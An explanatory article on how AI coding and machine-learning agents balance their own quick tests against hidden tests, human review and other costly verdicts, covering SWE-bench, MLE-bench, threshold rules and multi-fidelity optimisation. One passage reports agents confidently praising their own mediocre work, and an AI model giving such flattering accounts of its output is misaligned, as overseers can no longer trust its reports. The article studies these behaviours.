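# How AI agents weigh cheap internal tests against costly external verdicts

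## Cheap checks and costly verdicts

An AI agent that writes software or runs experiments has to judge its own work long before anyone else does. It relies mostly on checks it can run in seconds or minutes, such as a small test program or a score on data it has set aside. The judgement that counts comes later, usually only once, from a source the agent can't access, such as hidden tests, the final ranking of a competition, or a person who reads the code and decides whether to use it. Researchers in machine learning and software engineering have begun to measure how reliable the agents' own checks are and how much agents rely on them.

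SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function called kernS that turns text into a formula. A user reported that it crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". Suppose an agent gets this report together with SymPy's code. It finds the faulty lines, edits them, and writes a short test that runs kernS on the same text and compares the result with the formula 2x/(x−1). The test passes and the agent hands in its edit. The evaluators then run their own tests, which the agent has never seen, and only those determine whether the bug counts as fixed. Here the hidden test makes the same comparison, which almost anyone would think of, so passing the agent's test is strong evidence that the edit will pass the hidden one. For many other bugs, the hidden test is harder to anticipate, and the agent's own test is weaker evidence.

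An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next command. The scaffold is the program that gives the model tools, prompts and feedback. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a harness. A unit test is a few lines of code that run one small part of a program on a known input and report an error if the output differs from what the test's author expected. Much of the trouble with unit tests arises because that expectation can be wrong.

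A cheap check is a test or score that the agent can run during the work using few resources. The external verdict is the authoritative judgement at the end. More generally, a proxy is a quantity the agent can measure, and its target is the quantity that matters.

The kernS bug comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects that provides much of the evidence on coding agents. An agent sees the text of the issue and the code but not the tests used to judge its edit. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to create the set, which led to 68% of them being removed. OpenAI has since stopped using it to measure its newest models. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated"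 because its tasks have appeared in models' training data. Recorded runs can still be used to compare an agent's own tests with the hidden ones, though a model that remembers the fix has less need to test anything.

### The ladder of feedback

The agent's own tests are the cheapest check. Their cost is in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for a model's reading and writing. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which seldom writes test files unprompted, to write at least one per issue. Its output per issue grew by about 20%, a modest increase. But the same agent interprets the bug report and writes both the program and the test. If it has misunderstood what the function should do, the test will probably contain the same mistake, and the program will pass. A test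 with a wrong expectation can also lead the agent to change code that was correct, as Chen and colleagues point out.

The project's existing tests are the next level up. The project's developers wrote them, so they reflect knowledge of how the software should behave that the agent may lack, and running them takes only computing time. They are good at catching edits that break something else, but they usually don't detect the bug the agent is trying to fix, because a test that covered it would already have been failing.

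Hidden tests fill that gap. On SWE-bench Verified, they come from the change a human developer originally made to resolve the issue. Some failed before that change and passed after it, and the rest passed both before and after. An edit has to pass all of them. The tests take little computing time to run, but their verdict is "costly" to the agent because it comes only once, after the work is over. If an agent could run the hidden tests at will, it would soon adjust its code to them, and they would become another cheap check.

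Hidden tests are sometimes wrong too. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a user of the library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its "copy" option. The hidden test passes only if the function prints a particular warning, word for word, that the option is obsolete. The maintainers chose that wording in a discussion the agent cannot read, so an agent that sensibly made the option work would fail. Developers screened SWE-bench Verified for tasks like this one, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

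Between fixed tests and human review, some evaluations use a second language model as a grader. Anthropic says this handles open-ended work better than fixed tests do, but costs more, gives varying answers and needs checking against human judgement. The most expensive check is review by a person who knows the project. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects by the hour to review 296 AI-written patches as they would review any contribution. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the hidden tests. Some of their objections were about style, and others were that the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem.

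That figure already allows for the reviewers' own inconsistency. METR included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before, without telling the reviewers which these were, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. The agents also had only one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would, so the result describes first drafts by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Still, a gap of this size means that a patch can pass the hidden tests without being usable. The reviewers' verdict, the highest rung, is also subject to error.

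Machine-learning work has a similar ladder of checks. The standard setting is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate predictive model. In the paper's runs, an agent has up to 24 hours per competition. Its final predictions are scored on a hidden test set and compared with the scores of the original human entrants. Kaggle often lets competitors submit up to five times a day and see a public score, whereas MLE-bench lets an agent check its file's format without limit but shows it no score. The agent therefore has to hold back part of its training data, measure each candidate model on that part, and choose by the resulting validation score.

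### What a pass is worth

A cheap check can accept a wrong result, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false fail. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two errors for what it calls weak and strong verification, and derives from them a rule for when to accept, reject or seek the costly verdict.

Invented numbers make the effect easy to see. Suppose 70% of the programs an agent writes are correct. Correct programs pass its own tests 90% of the time, and wrong ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 programs:

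| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The chance that a program is correct, given that it passed, is the number of correct passes over all passes:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.63}{0.69} \approx 91\%$$

For a program that failed, the same calculation gives

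$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.07}{0.31} \approx 23\%$$

The tests are informative but not conclusive. A pass raises the probability that a program is correct from 70% to 91%, and a failure lowers it to 23%. An agent that treats every pass as proof will hand in 60 wrong programs among the 690 that pass, and one that rewrites every program that fails will discard 70 correct ones. But an agent can also rely too little on its tests. If it ignored them and handed in all 1,000 programs, 310 of those would have less than a one in four chance of being correct. If it sent every program out for human review, 690 of the 1,000 reviews would go to programs that were already 91% likely to be correct.

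The 91% figure also depends on how often the agent's programs are correct and how often wrong programs pass, and the agent may not know either rate. On harder bugs, where only 30% of its programs are correct, a program that passes the same tests has a 66% chance of being correct. If 70% are correct but wrong programs pass 60% of the time, because the tests reflect the same misunderstandings as the programs, the chance is 78%, and an agent that still believes 91% is overconfident. If wrong programs pass only 5% of the time, the chance is 98%, and the agent is underconfident. To find out which case holds, the agent has to compare test results with external verdicts, which are scarce by assumption.

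Both failings occur in practice. Engineers at Anthropic report that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre. This is an agent's opinion of its work, which is less objective than a test it has run, and the engineers saw the problem most where quality is a matter of taste. The opposite failing appears in experiments by Chan and colleagues, who gave every agent a free tool for checking that its file was valid and encouraged the agents to use it, but the agents did not always do so. With OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in those experiments, 98% of runs produced a file but only 83% produced a valid one.

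A low score can also mislead, by making a good idea look like a failure. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that added a second prediction task to a model of molecular properties and saw its score get worse. The agent looked for the reason and noticed that training had used 15 minutes of the nine hours available and that the model was still improving. It then trained a larger model for longer, and the result reached medal standard.

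### Noise and bias

Adding a second test can help a lot when the first is unreliable, provided the two make their mistakes independently. If they do, and have the same error rates, 567 correct programs and 12 wrong ones pass both, so a program that passes both has a 98% chance of being correct. But if the second test rests on the same misreading of the bug report as the first, the same 60 wrong programs pass again, and the chance of being correct stays at 91%.

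Collecting more data of the same kind reduces a proxy's noise, which is random error, but not its bias, which is systematic error.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give examples of both noise and bias from MLE-bench. When an agent splits its data at random to get a validation score, a mediocre model will sometimes get an easy set of examples and beat a better one. The size of this noise is predictable. A model that is right 80% of the time has a typical error in its score of 4 percentage points when measured on 100 examples, and 0.4 points on 10,000. Their example of bias comes from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, or whether they had called it a tie. The score was log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and for which 0 is perfect. One agent's code stored the true outcomes as words but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0,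 1 and 2. The function found no matches, raised no error, and returned 0.0 whatever the predictions were. More examples would not have changed the score, and any search that keeps the best-scoring candidate would have kept this unremarkable model to the end.

Repeating a test on different data splits exposes noise, because the score varies from one split to the next. A biased test can still look reliable, because its scores may be consistent. An agent learns something from agreement among its checks only if they could have been wrong independently. Checks often lack that independence when one model wrote them all in one session from the same reading of the task.

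### Where the evidence comes from

Once the error rates of an agent's tests are known, researchers can use mathematical models to calculate what the agent should do and how those rates change when it searches through many candidates. The rates themselves come from experiments that run tests written by language models on programs already known to be right or wrong. Most of these programs are small and self-contained, so the rates may not hold for a large codebase.

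Recorded runs come closer to real work because they show what agents do when nobody interferes, but they are weak evidence about causes. Chen and colleagues found that agents run their own tests more often on issues they fail to solve. Hard bugs probably lead to both more testing and more failure, so this finding is not good evidence that testing does harm. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time, such as whether the agent can see the tests or how long it may search. However, some of the tasks are contrived to make the proxy diverge from the target. Results from those tasks show that divergence can happen, but are much less informative about how often it does.

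Audits check the external verdict by examining whether the hidden tests were fair and whether a person would accept the work that passed them. Audits also rely on someone's judgment, which can vary. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted.

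## Theory: when to accept a cheap check and when to pay for the verdict

After running its tests, an agent can accept the program, discard it, or request an external verdict before deciding. The best choice depends on how likely the program is to be correct and how the cost of a verdict compares with the harm of a mistake. Kiyani and colleagues derive their rule for this choice from a model that covers any answer from a language model, including a program.

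### Three actions and their costs

In the model, the cheap check gives each program a score w between 0 and 1, with higher scores for programs that look more likely to be correct. The external verdict g is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The agent sees only w unless it pays to learn g. A policy assigns an action to each score: accept the program, reject it or ask for the verdict. The verdict is always right in the model, and an agent that asks follows it, so the agent makes mistakes only when it acts on the score alone.

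Three numbers describe a policy: the share of wrong programs it accepts without asking (its false-pass rate), the share of correct programs it rejects without asking (its false-fail rate), and how often it asks. The best policy minimises a weighted sum:

$$\Pr(\text{ask}) + \lambda_1 \Pr(\text{accept} \mid g=0) + \lambda_2 \Pr(\text{reject} \mid g=1)$$

The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much each error rate matters compared with asking. Suppose also that the score is calibrated, so that 80% of the programs scored 0.8 are correct. The cost of each action then depends only on the score:

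- Asking costs 1, which serves as the unit.
- Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − w. The false-pass rate counts only wrong programs, which make up a fraction α0 of the total, so one false pass costs λ1/α0. The expected cost of accepting is (λ1/α0)(1 − w).
- Rejecting is a mistake with probability w. If a fraction α1 of programs are correct, its expected cost is (λ2/α1)w.

As the score rises, the expected loss from accepting falls and the expected loss from rejecting rises, while the loss from asking for the verdict stays the same. The best policy is therefore to reject below a lower threshold, accept above an upper one, and ask in between.

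Take again the agent whose programs are correct 70% of the time, so that α1 = 0.7 and α0 = 0.3, and set λ1 = 3 and λ2 = 2.8. Accepting a wrong program then costs as much as 10 verdicts, and discarding a correct one as much as 4. Accepting is cheaper than asking when 10(1 − w) < 1, which means a score above 0.90. Rejecting is cheaper than asking when 4w < 1, which means a score below 0.25. With the test error rates used earlier, a pass implied a 91% chance of being correct and a failure 23%:

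| | Chance of being correct | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail | 23% | 7.74 | **0.90** | 1 |
| No tests run | 70% | 3.00 | 2.80 | **1** |
| Tests pass | 91% | **0.87** | 3.65 | 1 |

Both results fall just outside the range where asking for a verdict is worthwhile, so the agent should act on its tests. Over 1,000 programs, it would accept 60 wrong ones and discard 70 correct ones, a loss equivalent to 600 + 280 = 880 verdicts. Without tests, it would do best to ask every time, using 1,000 verdicts. The tests save 120 verdicts, so they are worth running if each takes less than 0.12 of the resources of a verdict. Decision theorists call this saving the value of information.

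A test can have no value even when its result changes the probability that a program is correct. In the earlier case where wrong programs pass 60% of the time, a program has a 78% chance of being correct after a pass and 37% after a failure. The agent should ask for the verdict either way, as it would without the test. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that rely on stored memories. An imperfect check has no value when the stakes are so low that the agent would act whatever the result, or so high that it would hold back regardless.

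The two thresholds also depend on the cost of a verdict relative to the cost of a mistake. If that ratio rose to about 2.9 times its current value, the thresholds would meet at 0.71. Above that ratio, asking for a verdict would never be the cheapest action, and the agent should accept everything scored above 0.71 and reject the rest.

### Calibrated and decisive scores

A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding when to request a verdict. A check that gave every program a score of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated for this agent, since 70% of its programs are correct, but the agent would have to request a verdict for every program. To reduce the number of requests, scores must also often be close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

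In the experiment, one language model scored another's solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. On easier problems (level 2 of 5), the average score was 0.90 for correct solutions and 0.33 for wrong ones. On the hardest (level 5), it was 0.64 for correct solutions and 0.26 for wrong ones. Correct solutions to hard problems therefore often received inconclusive scores.

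Decisive scores are harmful if they are badly calibrated. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) used two much smaller models as the cheap check on MATH, which gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. The overconfident agent described earlier, which puts the chance that a program is correct at 91% when it is really 78%, will accept each program at an expected loss equal to 2.2 verdicts, when it could have requested one verdict instead.

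### Learning the thresholds from occasional verdicts

The two-threshold rule needs a calibrated score and the share of programs that are correct, and an agent usually has neither. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that does without both. Its operator chooses the error rates to tolerate, for example 15% for false passes and 15% for false fails. The algorithm starts from two provisional thresholds and handles each new answer as follows:

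1. It obtains the cheap score.
2. If the score lies between the thresholds, it asks for the verdict and follows it.
3. If the score lies above the upper threshold, it usually accepts, and if the score lies below the lower threshold, it usually rejects. In both cases it asks anyway with a small probability.
4. Whenever it has asked, it uses the verdict to adjust a threshold.

A verdict of "wrong" moves the upper threshold τ, and a verdict of "correct" moves the lower one. The adjustment to the upper threshold is

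$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta \, \frac{\mathbf{1}[w > \tau] - \varepsilon}{q}$$

where η is the step size, ε is the tolerated false-pass rate, q is the probability with which the algorithm asked in this case, and the bracket equals 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 if it was not. A wrong answer that scored above the threshold pushes the threshold up, and a wrong answer that scored below it lets the threshold drift down. With ε at 15%, an upward push is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as large as a downward drift. The two balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold, which is the rate the operator chose. A further condition keeps the thresholds from crossing.

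The algorithm needs the occasional questions in step 3 to discover when its upper threshold is too low. Suppose the threshold starts so low that nearly every answer scores above it. Without those questions, the algorithm would accept nearly every answer and receive almost no verdicts. Dividing by q corrects for how rare the questions are. If the algorithm asks about one in ten high-scoring answers, each wrong answer it finds represents about ten, so the algorithm moves the threshold ten times as far.

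Kiyani and colleagues proved that this works for any sequence of tasks, any model and any cheap check, however poor. After N wrong answers, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-pass rate is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1 + 2\eta/q}{\eta N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}} + \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq}$$

where q is now the smallest probability of asking. The same bound holds for false fails, with N counting correct answers. The terms after ε shrink as N grows, but slowly. With a step size of 0.05, a one-in-ten chance of asking and 95% confidence, they add 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, 10 after 10,000 and 3 after 100,000. For a project with a few hundred bugs, the guarantee is too loose to be of much use, though the actual error rate may be far below the bound.

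The guarantee also holds only on average over all tasks. An agent could accept 10% of its 800 wrong programs on routine bugs and 35% of its 200 wrong programs on unusual ones, and still meet a 15% target. Kiyani and colleagues note this limit and attribute it to thresholds that depend only on the score, not on the task. The target also doesn't control what share of the accepted programs are wrong. If only 30% of programs are correct, a false-pass rate of 15% lets through 105 wrong programs per 1,000 and at most 300 correct ones, so at least 26% of the programs the agent accepts are wrong.

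Finally, the algorithm needs verdicts while the work is going on, so an agent working on a single bug from SWE-bench Verified could not use it. A company could use it if it runs agents on thousands of bugs and can pay reviewers to check some of the results.

### How well the algorithm works

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each proposal, and a program that knew the solution supplied the verdict. In the runs without verdicts, the system generated several candidates for each step and took the highest-scoring one.

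| Policy | Puzzles solved | Verdicts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 33.6% | 0 |
| Algorithm, 20% target for both errors | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Algorithm, 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm, 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Always ask | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With the 1% target, the algorithm solved nearly as many puzzles as always asking for a verdict did, and it used 46% fewer verdicts. On the hardest MATH problems, it cut verdicts by less and lost more accuracy. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 verdicts per problem, while always asking reached 63.5% with 2.8. This fits the theory, because the scores on those problems were the least decisive.

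In both experiments the verdict was actually cheap, because it came from a program or from a second model with the answer key. Counting calls is a reasonable stand-in for the cost of a human reviewer, but the experiments did not account for a reviewer's mistakes.

Results with weaker checks were much worse. Hajihashemi and Shen ran the same algorithm on four sets of problems, using the two small models as checks and a target of 20% for both error rates. The false-pass rate exceeded the target in all eight cases, at 26% to 84%. The short runs may partly explain the overshoots, since each had only 200 to 600 problems and the guarantee allows large overshoots at that size. In further runs on MATH, the larger of the two models came closer to the target, with false-pass rates of 20% to 36%.

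Hajihashemi and Shen proposed a version that chooses between the two small models for each answer and also counts how many of the other candidate answers agree with it. This version kept both error rates below 20% on all four sets, at a lower total cost. It changed both the choice of checker and the score, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped more. The new score could well account for much of the gain, because the original algorithm didn't use agreement between answers as evidence.

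The closest evidence for coding agents comes from *SWE-VERIFIER*, in which Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each command an agent proposed on SWE-bench Verified. If the score was low, the agent generated alternatives and the small model picked the best. This happened on 3.4% of steps and raised the share of bugs fixed from 75.5% to 77.2%, while costs rose 9%, not counting the small model. When the agent instead generated alternatives at every step and judged them itself, it fixed 75.3% at more than three times the original cost. The 1.7-point gain is not much larger than the reported variation of about 1 point, but the saving over checking every step is clear. The extra check was still a model's judgment, so the result supports selective checking in general more than this particular algorithm.

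### Deferring, revising and buying more evidence

Kiyani and colleagues present their problem as a case of learning to defer, in which a machine learning system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Such systems can usually use the full case, for example a medical image, and may learn that certain kinds of case need an expert. Selective Strong Verification uses only the score, but it can control the two kinds of error separately and does not require future tasks to resemble past ones.

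The two-threshold rule also leaves out something agents do all the time, which is to revise a program and test it again. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, included this option. They drew on Abraham Wald's work from 1947 on when to stop collecting evidence and on Ronald Howard's from 1966 on what evidence is worth. Their controller keeps a running estimate b of the chance that the current program is correct. It can buy another cheap check, have the model revise the program, pay for the verdict, or stop, and it picks whichever has the highest expected value. Each check updates b by the same calculation that gave 91% and 23% above. A revision changes it to

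$$b(1 - p_{\text{break}}) + (1 - b)\,p_{\text{fix}}$$

where p_fix is the chance that revising repairs a wrong program and p_break is the chance that it spoils a correct one. If p_fix were 40% and p_break 5%, revising a program that had failed its tests would raise its chance of being correct from 23% to 52%. Discarding it would then probably be a mistake, depending on what the revision costs.

Papamarkou and colleagues compared their controller with simpler policies, using six models and nine coding benchmarks. The controller helped most when verdicts were expensive, few first attempts were correct, and the cheap checks were informative but unreliable. When the visible tests predicted the hidden ones well, it was better to get a verdict on every program that passed the visible tests. When verdicts were cheap or most programs were already correct, it was better to get a verdict on every program.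 The controller needs error rates for each check, which they estimated from programs with known verdicts. *Position* (2026), which argues for this kind of control, acknowledges that working out the exact value of every possible check can take too much computation. Practical controllers therefore approximate it.

These models take the internal test's score as given and consider one candidate at a time. Dividing a budget among many candidates is a different problem, and picking the highest-scoring candidate makes the score less reliable.

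### Whether agents make this choice well

Most agents have no such controller, and the language model itself decides whether to test further or commit. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) compared these decisions with the best possible ones. In their simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box or open one to check it, but each check shrinks the prize by a known factor. Suppose the boxes have a 4%, 68% and 28% chance of holding the prize, and each check leaves 20% of its value. Committing to the most likely box at once earns 0.68 of the prize on average. Checking that box first raises the chance of winning to 96%, because the agent can choose the 28% box if the first is empty, but the smaller prize reduces the average to 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.19.

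Across 100 such problems, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the best policy 94% of the time when the prompt stated the chances and 23% of the time when it did not. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no agent can find the best policy without knowing the chances. In one published transcript, the model assumed that the boxes were equally likely and worked out the right choice for that assumption. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model followed the best policy only 20% of the time, even when it knew the chances.

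In a second task, closer to programming, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its column separator, its quotation mark, or whether to skip a header line. It could test any of these details first or just run its code and see whether it worked. Hints in the file's name were right about two thirds of the time. Ding and colleagues varied how heavily testing was penalized relative to running code, so that testing first was sometimes wasteful. The agent always tested first, even after reinforcement learning that rewarded keeping the penalties low.

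When a separate small model supplied probabilities based on the file name, the agent began to run its code first when the penalty for doing so was small, but the average reward after training rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. The gain was clear when the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for testing. It was absent when the penalty for running code was at least twice as large, because testing first was then usually right. Less accurate probabilities gradually reduced the benefit, and confidently wrong ones did the most harm. On a separate set of factual questions, the model's stated confidence was unreliable, with an average calibration error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling it against known answers cut the error to 0.03.

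Agents don't always act on their judgements, even accurate ones. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents recognised the text as useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions, and on the rest they usually kept searching until they ran out of steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

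The basic prompt did not mention the step limit, so continuing to search was not obviously unreasonable. But when Zhang and colleagues stated the limit, the smaller models mostly waited until the last permitted step. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly. Enforcing the rule through the scaffold raised every model's success rate when the search tool had failed.

On real bugs, it is harder to judge whether to stop. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, recorded about 6,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and applied the hidden tests to the agents' intermediate and final edits. Qwen3.6-27B, running in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, typically ran 18 more commands after its tests first passed, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of those runs, it then submitted the edit it already had. When the researchers asked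 it whether to submit as soon as its tests first passed, it answered yes only 6–7% of the time. In 61–72% of the cases where it carried on, the edit would already have passed the hidden tests.

That caution is not irrational in itself, because a 61–72% chance of being correct is well short of certainty, but most of the extra work changed nothing. In a repeat experiment, submitting once the tests had passed twice on the same edit cut costs by 23% and lowered the share of bugs fixed by 1 percentage point, though a loss of more than 2 points remains possible. In another scaffold, SWE-agent, the same rule lowered the share of bugs fixed by 2.8 points, because the agent later changed its edit in 40% of the runs that the rule would have stopped, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more edits than they repaired, so stopping early slightly raised the share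 of bugs fixed.

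## Theory: spending a budget across cheap and expensive evaluations

An agent that can write one program can usually write fifty, and must then decide which ones to put through a resource-intensive evaluation. Engineers had this problem long before language models. An aircraft designer can test a wing shape in a rough simulation or in a detailed one that takes far longer, and both use the same budget. Multi-fidelity optimization is the study of how to find the best candidate within such a budget. Fidelity is how closely an evaluation approximates the target, so the rough simulation has low fidelity and the detailed one has high fidelity.

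Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, give an example using a common method of estimating how data are distributed. The method has a setting called the bandwidth, which controls how much the estimate smooths the data. They scored a range of bandwidths on 3,000 data points and again on only 300. The two curves had similar shapes but peaked at different bandwidths. The small dataset could therefore be used to rule out bad bandwidths with less computation, but its peak was in the wrong place because of a bias that comes from the size of the dataset.

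### Dividing a budget of 100

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100, a cheap evaluation costs 1, an expensive one costs 20, and writing candidates is free. Candidate quality is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above the average. The agent will submit the best candidate that has received an expensive evaluation.

If it spends everything on expensive evaluations, it can test 5 candidates, and the best of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. It could instead evaluate 80 candidates cheaply and confirm the top scorer with one expensive evaluation. The highest of 80 cheap scores is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between cheap score and quality is r, the expected quality of that candidate is 2.43r. Screening therefore wins only if

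$$r > \frac{1.16}{2.43} \approx 0.48$$

This plan makes poor use of its one expensive evaluation, which comes after the choice and cannot change it. Confirming several candidates and keeping the best works better over most of the range. These are approximate average qualities for each way of dividing the budget:

| Cheap evaluations | Expensive evaluations | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
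| 0 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Screening beats the all-expensive plan once the correlation exceeds about 0.29 with two confirmations, 0.18 with three, and 0.10 with four. So a weak check can still be worth using, provided the agent doesn't use it to make the final choice. The correlation is weaker among the top scorers than among all candidates, so the agent still needs expensive evaluations to choose between them.

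The example assumes that the candidates are unrelated and the correlation is known. Most of the theory deals with the harder case where candidates resemble one another and the agent must learn how the two evaluations are related.

### Gaussian processes and the Kennedy and O'Hagan model

If a learning rate of 0.010 works well, 0.011 will probably work well too. A Gaussian process expresses this idea as a statistical model in which the unknown scores are jointly normal and the correlation between any two candidates' scores depends on how similar the candidates are. After a few tests, the model gives every untested candidate a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is small near tested candidates and large far from them. Bayesian optimization uses such a model to choose the next candidate to test.

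Researchers usually judge these methods by simple regret, the difference between the best possible score on the expensive evaluation and the best score the search has found on it. Cheap evaluations don't reduce regret by themselves, and in Kandasamy and colleagues' definition, regret is infinite until the first expensive evaluation.

In 2000, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a model of how a cheap simulation relates to an expensive one. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) states it as

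$$f_{\text{exp}}(x) = \rho \, f_{\text{cheap}}(x) + \delta(x)$$

where x is a candidate, ρ is a scaling factor, and δ is a correction that varies from candidate to candidate. Both the cheap function and the correction are Gaussian processes, so an expensive result for one candidate also improves the estimated correction for similar candidates.

Suppose a 15-minute training run gives a small model a score of 70 and a large one a score of 66, and ρ is 1. If a full run adds 5 points to small models and 14 to large ones, the final scores are 75 and 80, and the ranking reverses. If a full run adds 9 points to every model, the ranking stays the same. Bias in the short run can change which candidate ranks first only if it differs between candidates. A few full runs of each kind of model would show whether it differs between small and large ones.

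The model has to assume that the evaluations form a single sequence from least to most faithful. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) describes five simulators of colliding atomic nuclei that don't form such a sequence because they use different simplifications. Representing their relationships as a graph gives much better predictions. An agent's own tests and a project's existing tests are also hard to rank, since each kind catches faults that the other misses.

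### MF-GP-UCB

Kandasamy and colleagues' algorithm, MF-GP-UCB, starts from a stronger assumption. The cheap score may be wrong, but never by more than a known amount ζ:

$$|f_{\text{exp}}(x) - f_{\text{cheap}}(x)| \le \zeta \quad \text{for every candidate } x$$

The algorithm fits a separate Gaussian process to the results at each fidelity. It then computes two upper limits on each candidate's expensive score. The limit from the expensive results is the prediction plus a margin for uncertainty. The limit from the cheap results is the prediction, plus its margin, plus ζ. Both limits hold with high probability, so the lower one is the more informative:

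$$\varphi(x) = \min\big(\mu_{\text{cheap}}(x) + m_{\text{cheap}}(x) + \zeta,\;\; \mu_{\text{exp}}(x) + m_{\text{exp}}(x)\big)$$

where μ is a prediction and m is a margin, a multiple of the standard deviation. The algorithm always tests the candidate with the highest φ, since that candidate could still turn out to be the best. It uses the cheap evaluation if the cheap margin is at least a threshold γ, and the expensive one otherwise.

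Take scores out of 100, with ζ = 5 and γ = 3, and three candidates that have had no expensive evaluation:

| Candidate | Cheap prediction and margin | Limit from cheap results | Limit from expensive results | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 ± 2 | 77 | 90 | 77 |
| B | 72 ± 6 | 83 | 90 | 83 |
| C | 60 ± 2 | 67 | 90 | 67 |

The algorithm picks B and evaluates it cheaply, because B's margin of 6 exceeds the threshold of 3. Suppose the new prediction is 73 ± 2. B's limit is now 80, still the highest, but its margin is below the threshold, so B gets an expensive evaluation. More cheap tests of B would help little, because even if its cheap score were known exactly, its expensive score could still differ by up to 5 points either way. If the expensive score is 74, A becomes the most promising candidate, with a limit of 77. C can't score above 67, so it never needs an expensive evaluation.

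Kandasamy and colleagues proved that most expensive evaluations go to candidates whose cheap score is within ζ + 3γ of the best possible expensive score, which is 14 points here. Call this set G. Ignoring constants, and once the budget is large enough, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta_n \, \Psi_n(G)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of expensive evaluations the whole budget could buy, β sets the width of the margins and grows slowly, and Ψ measures how much n evaluations can reveal about the function within G. Expensive-only search has the same bound with the whole space in place of G. Since Ψ is roughly proportional to volume, a cheap function that narrows the search to a tenth of the space reduces the bound by a factor of about 3. If the cheap function is so poor that G covers everything, the bound is no worse than for expensive-only search, apart from constants and the initial outlay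 on cheap tests.

A simpler method is to search the cheap function thoroughly and then test its best candidates, in order, on the expensive function. Kandasamy and colleagues tried this on artificial test functions and found that regret often barely fell once the expensive tests began, because those tests were all near the cheap function's peak and the expensive function's peak was elsewhere. Extra confirmations helped in the budget example because each candidate's error was independent. Near a false peak, neighbouring candidates share an error, so confirming ten of them is not much better than confirming one.

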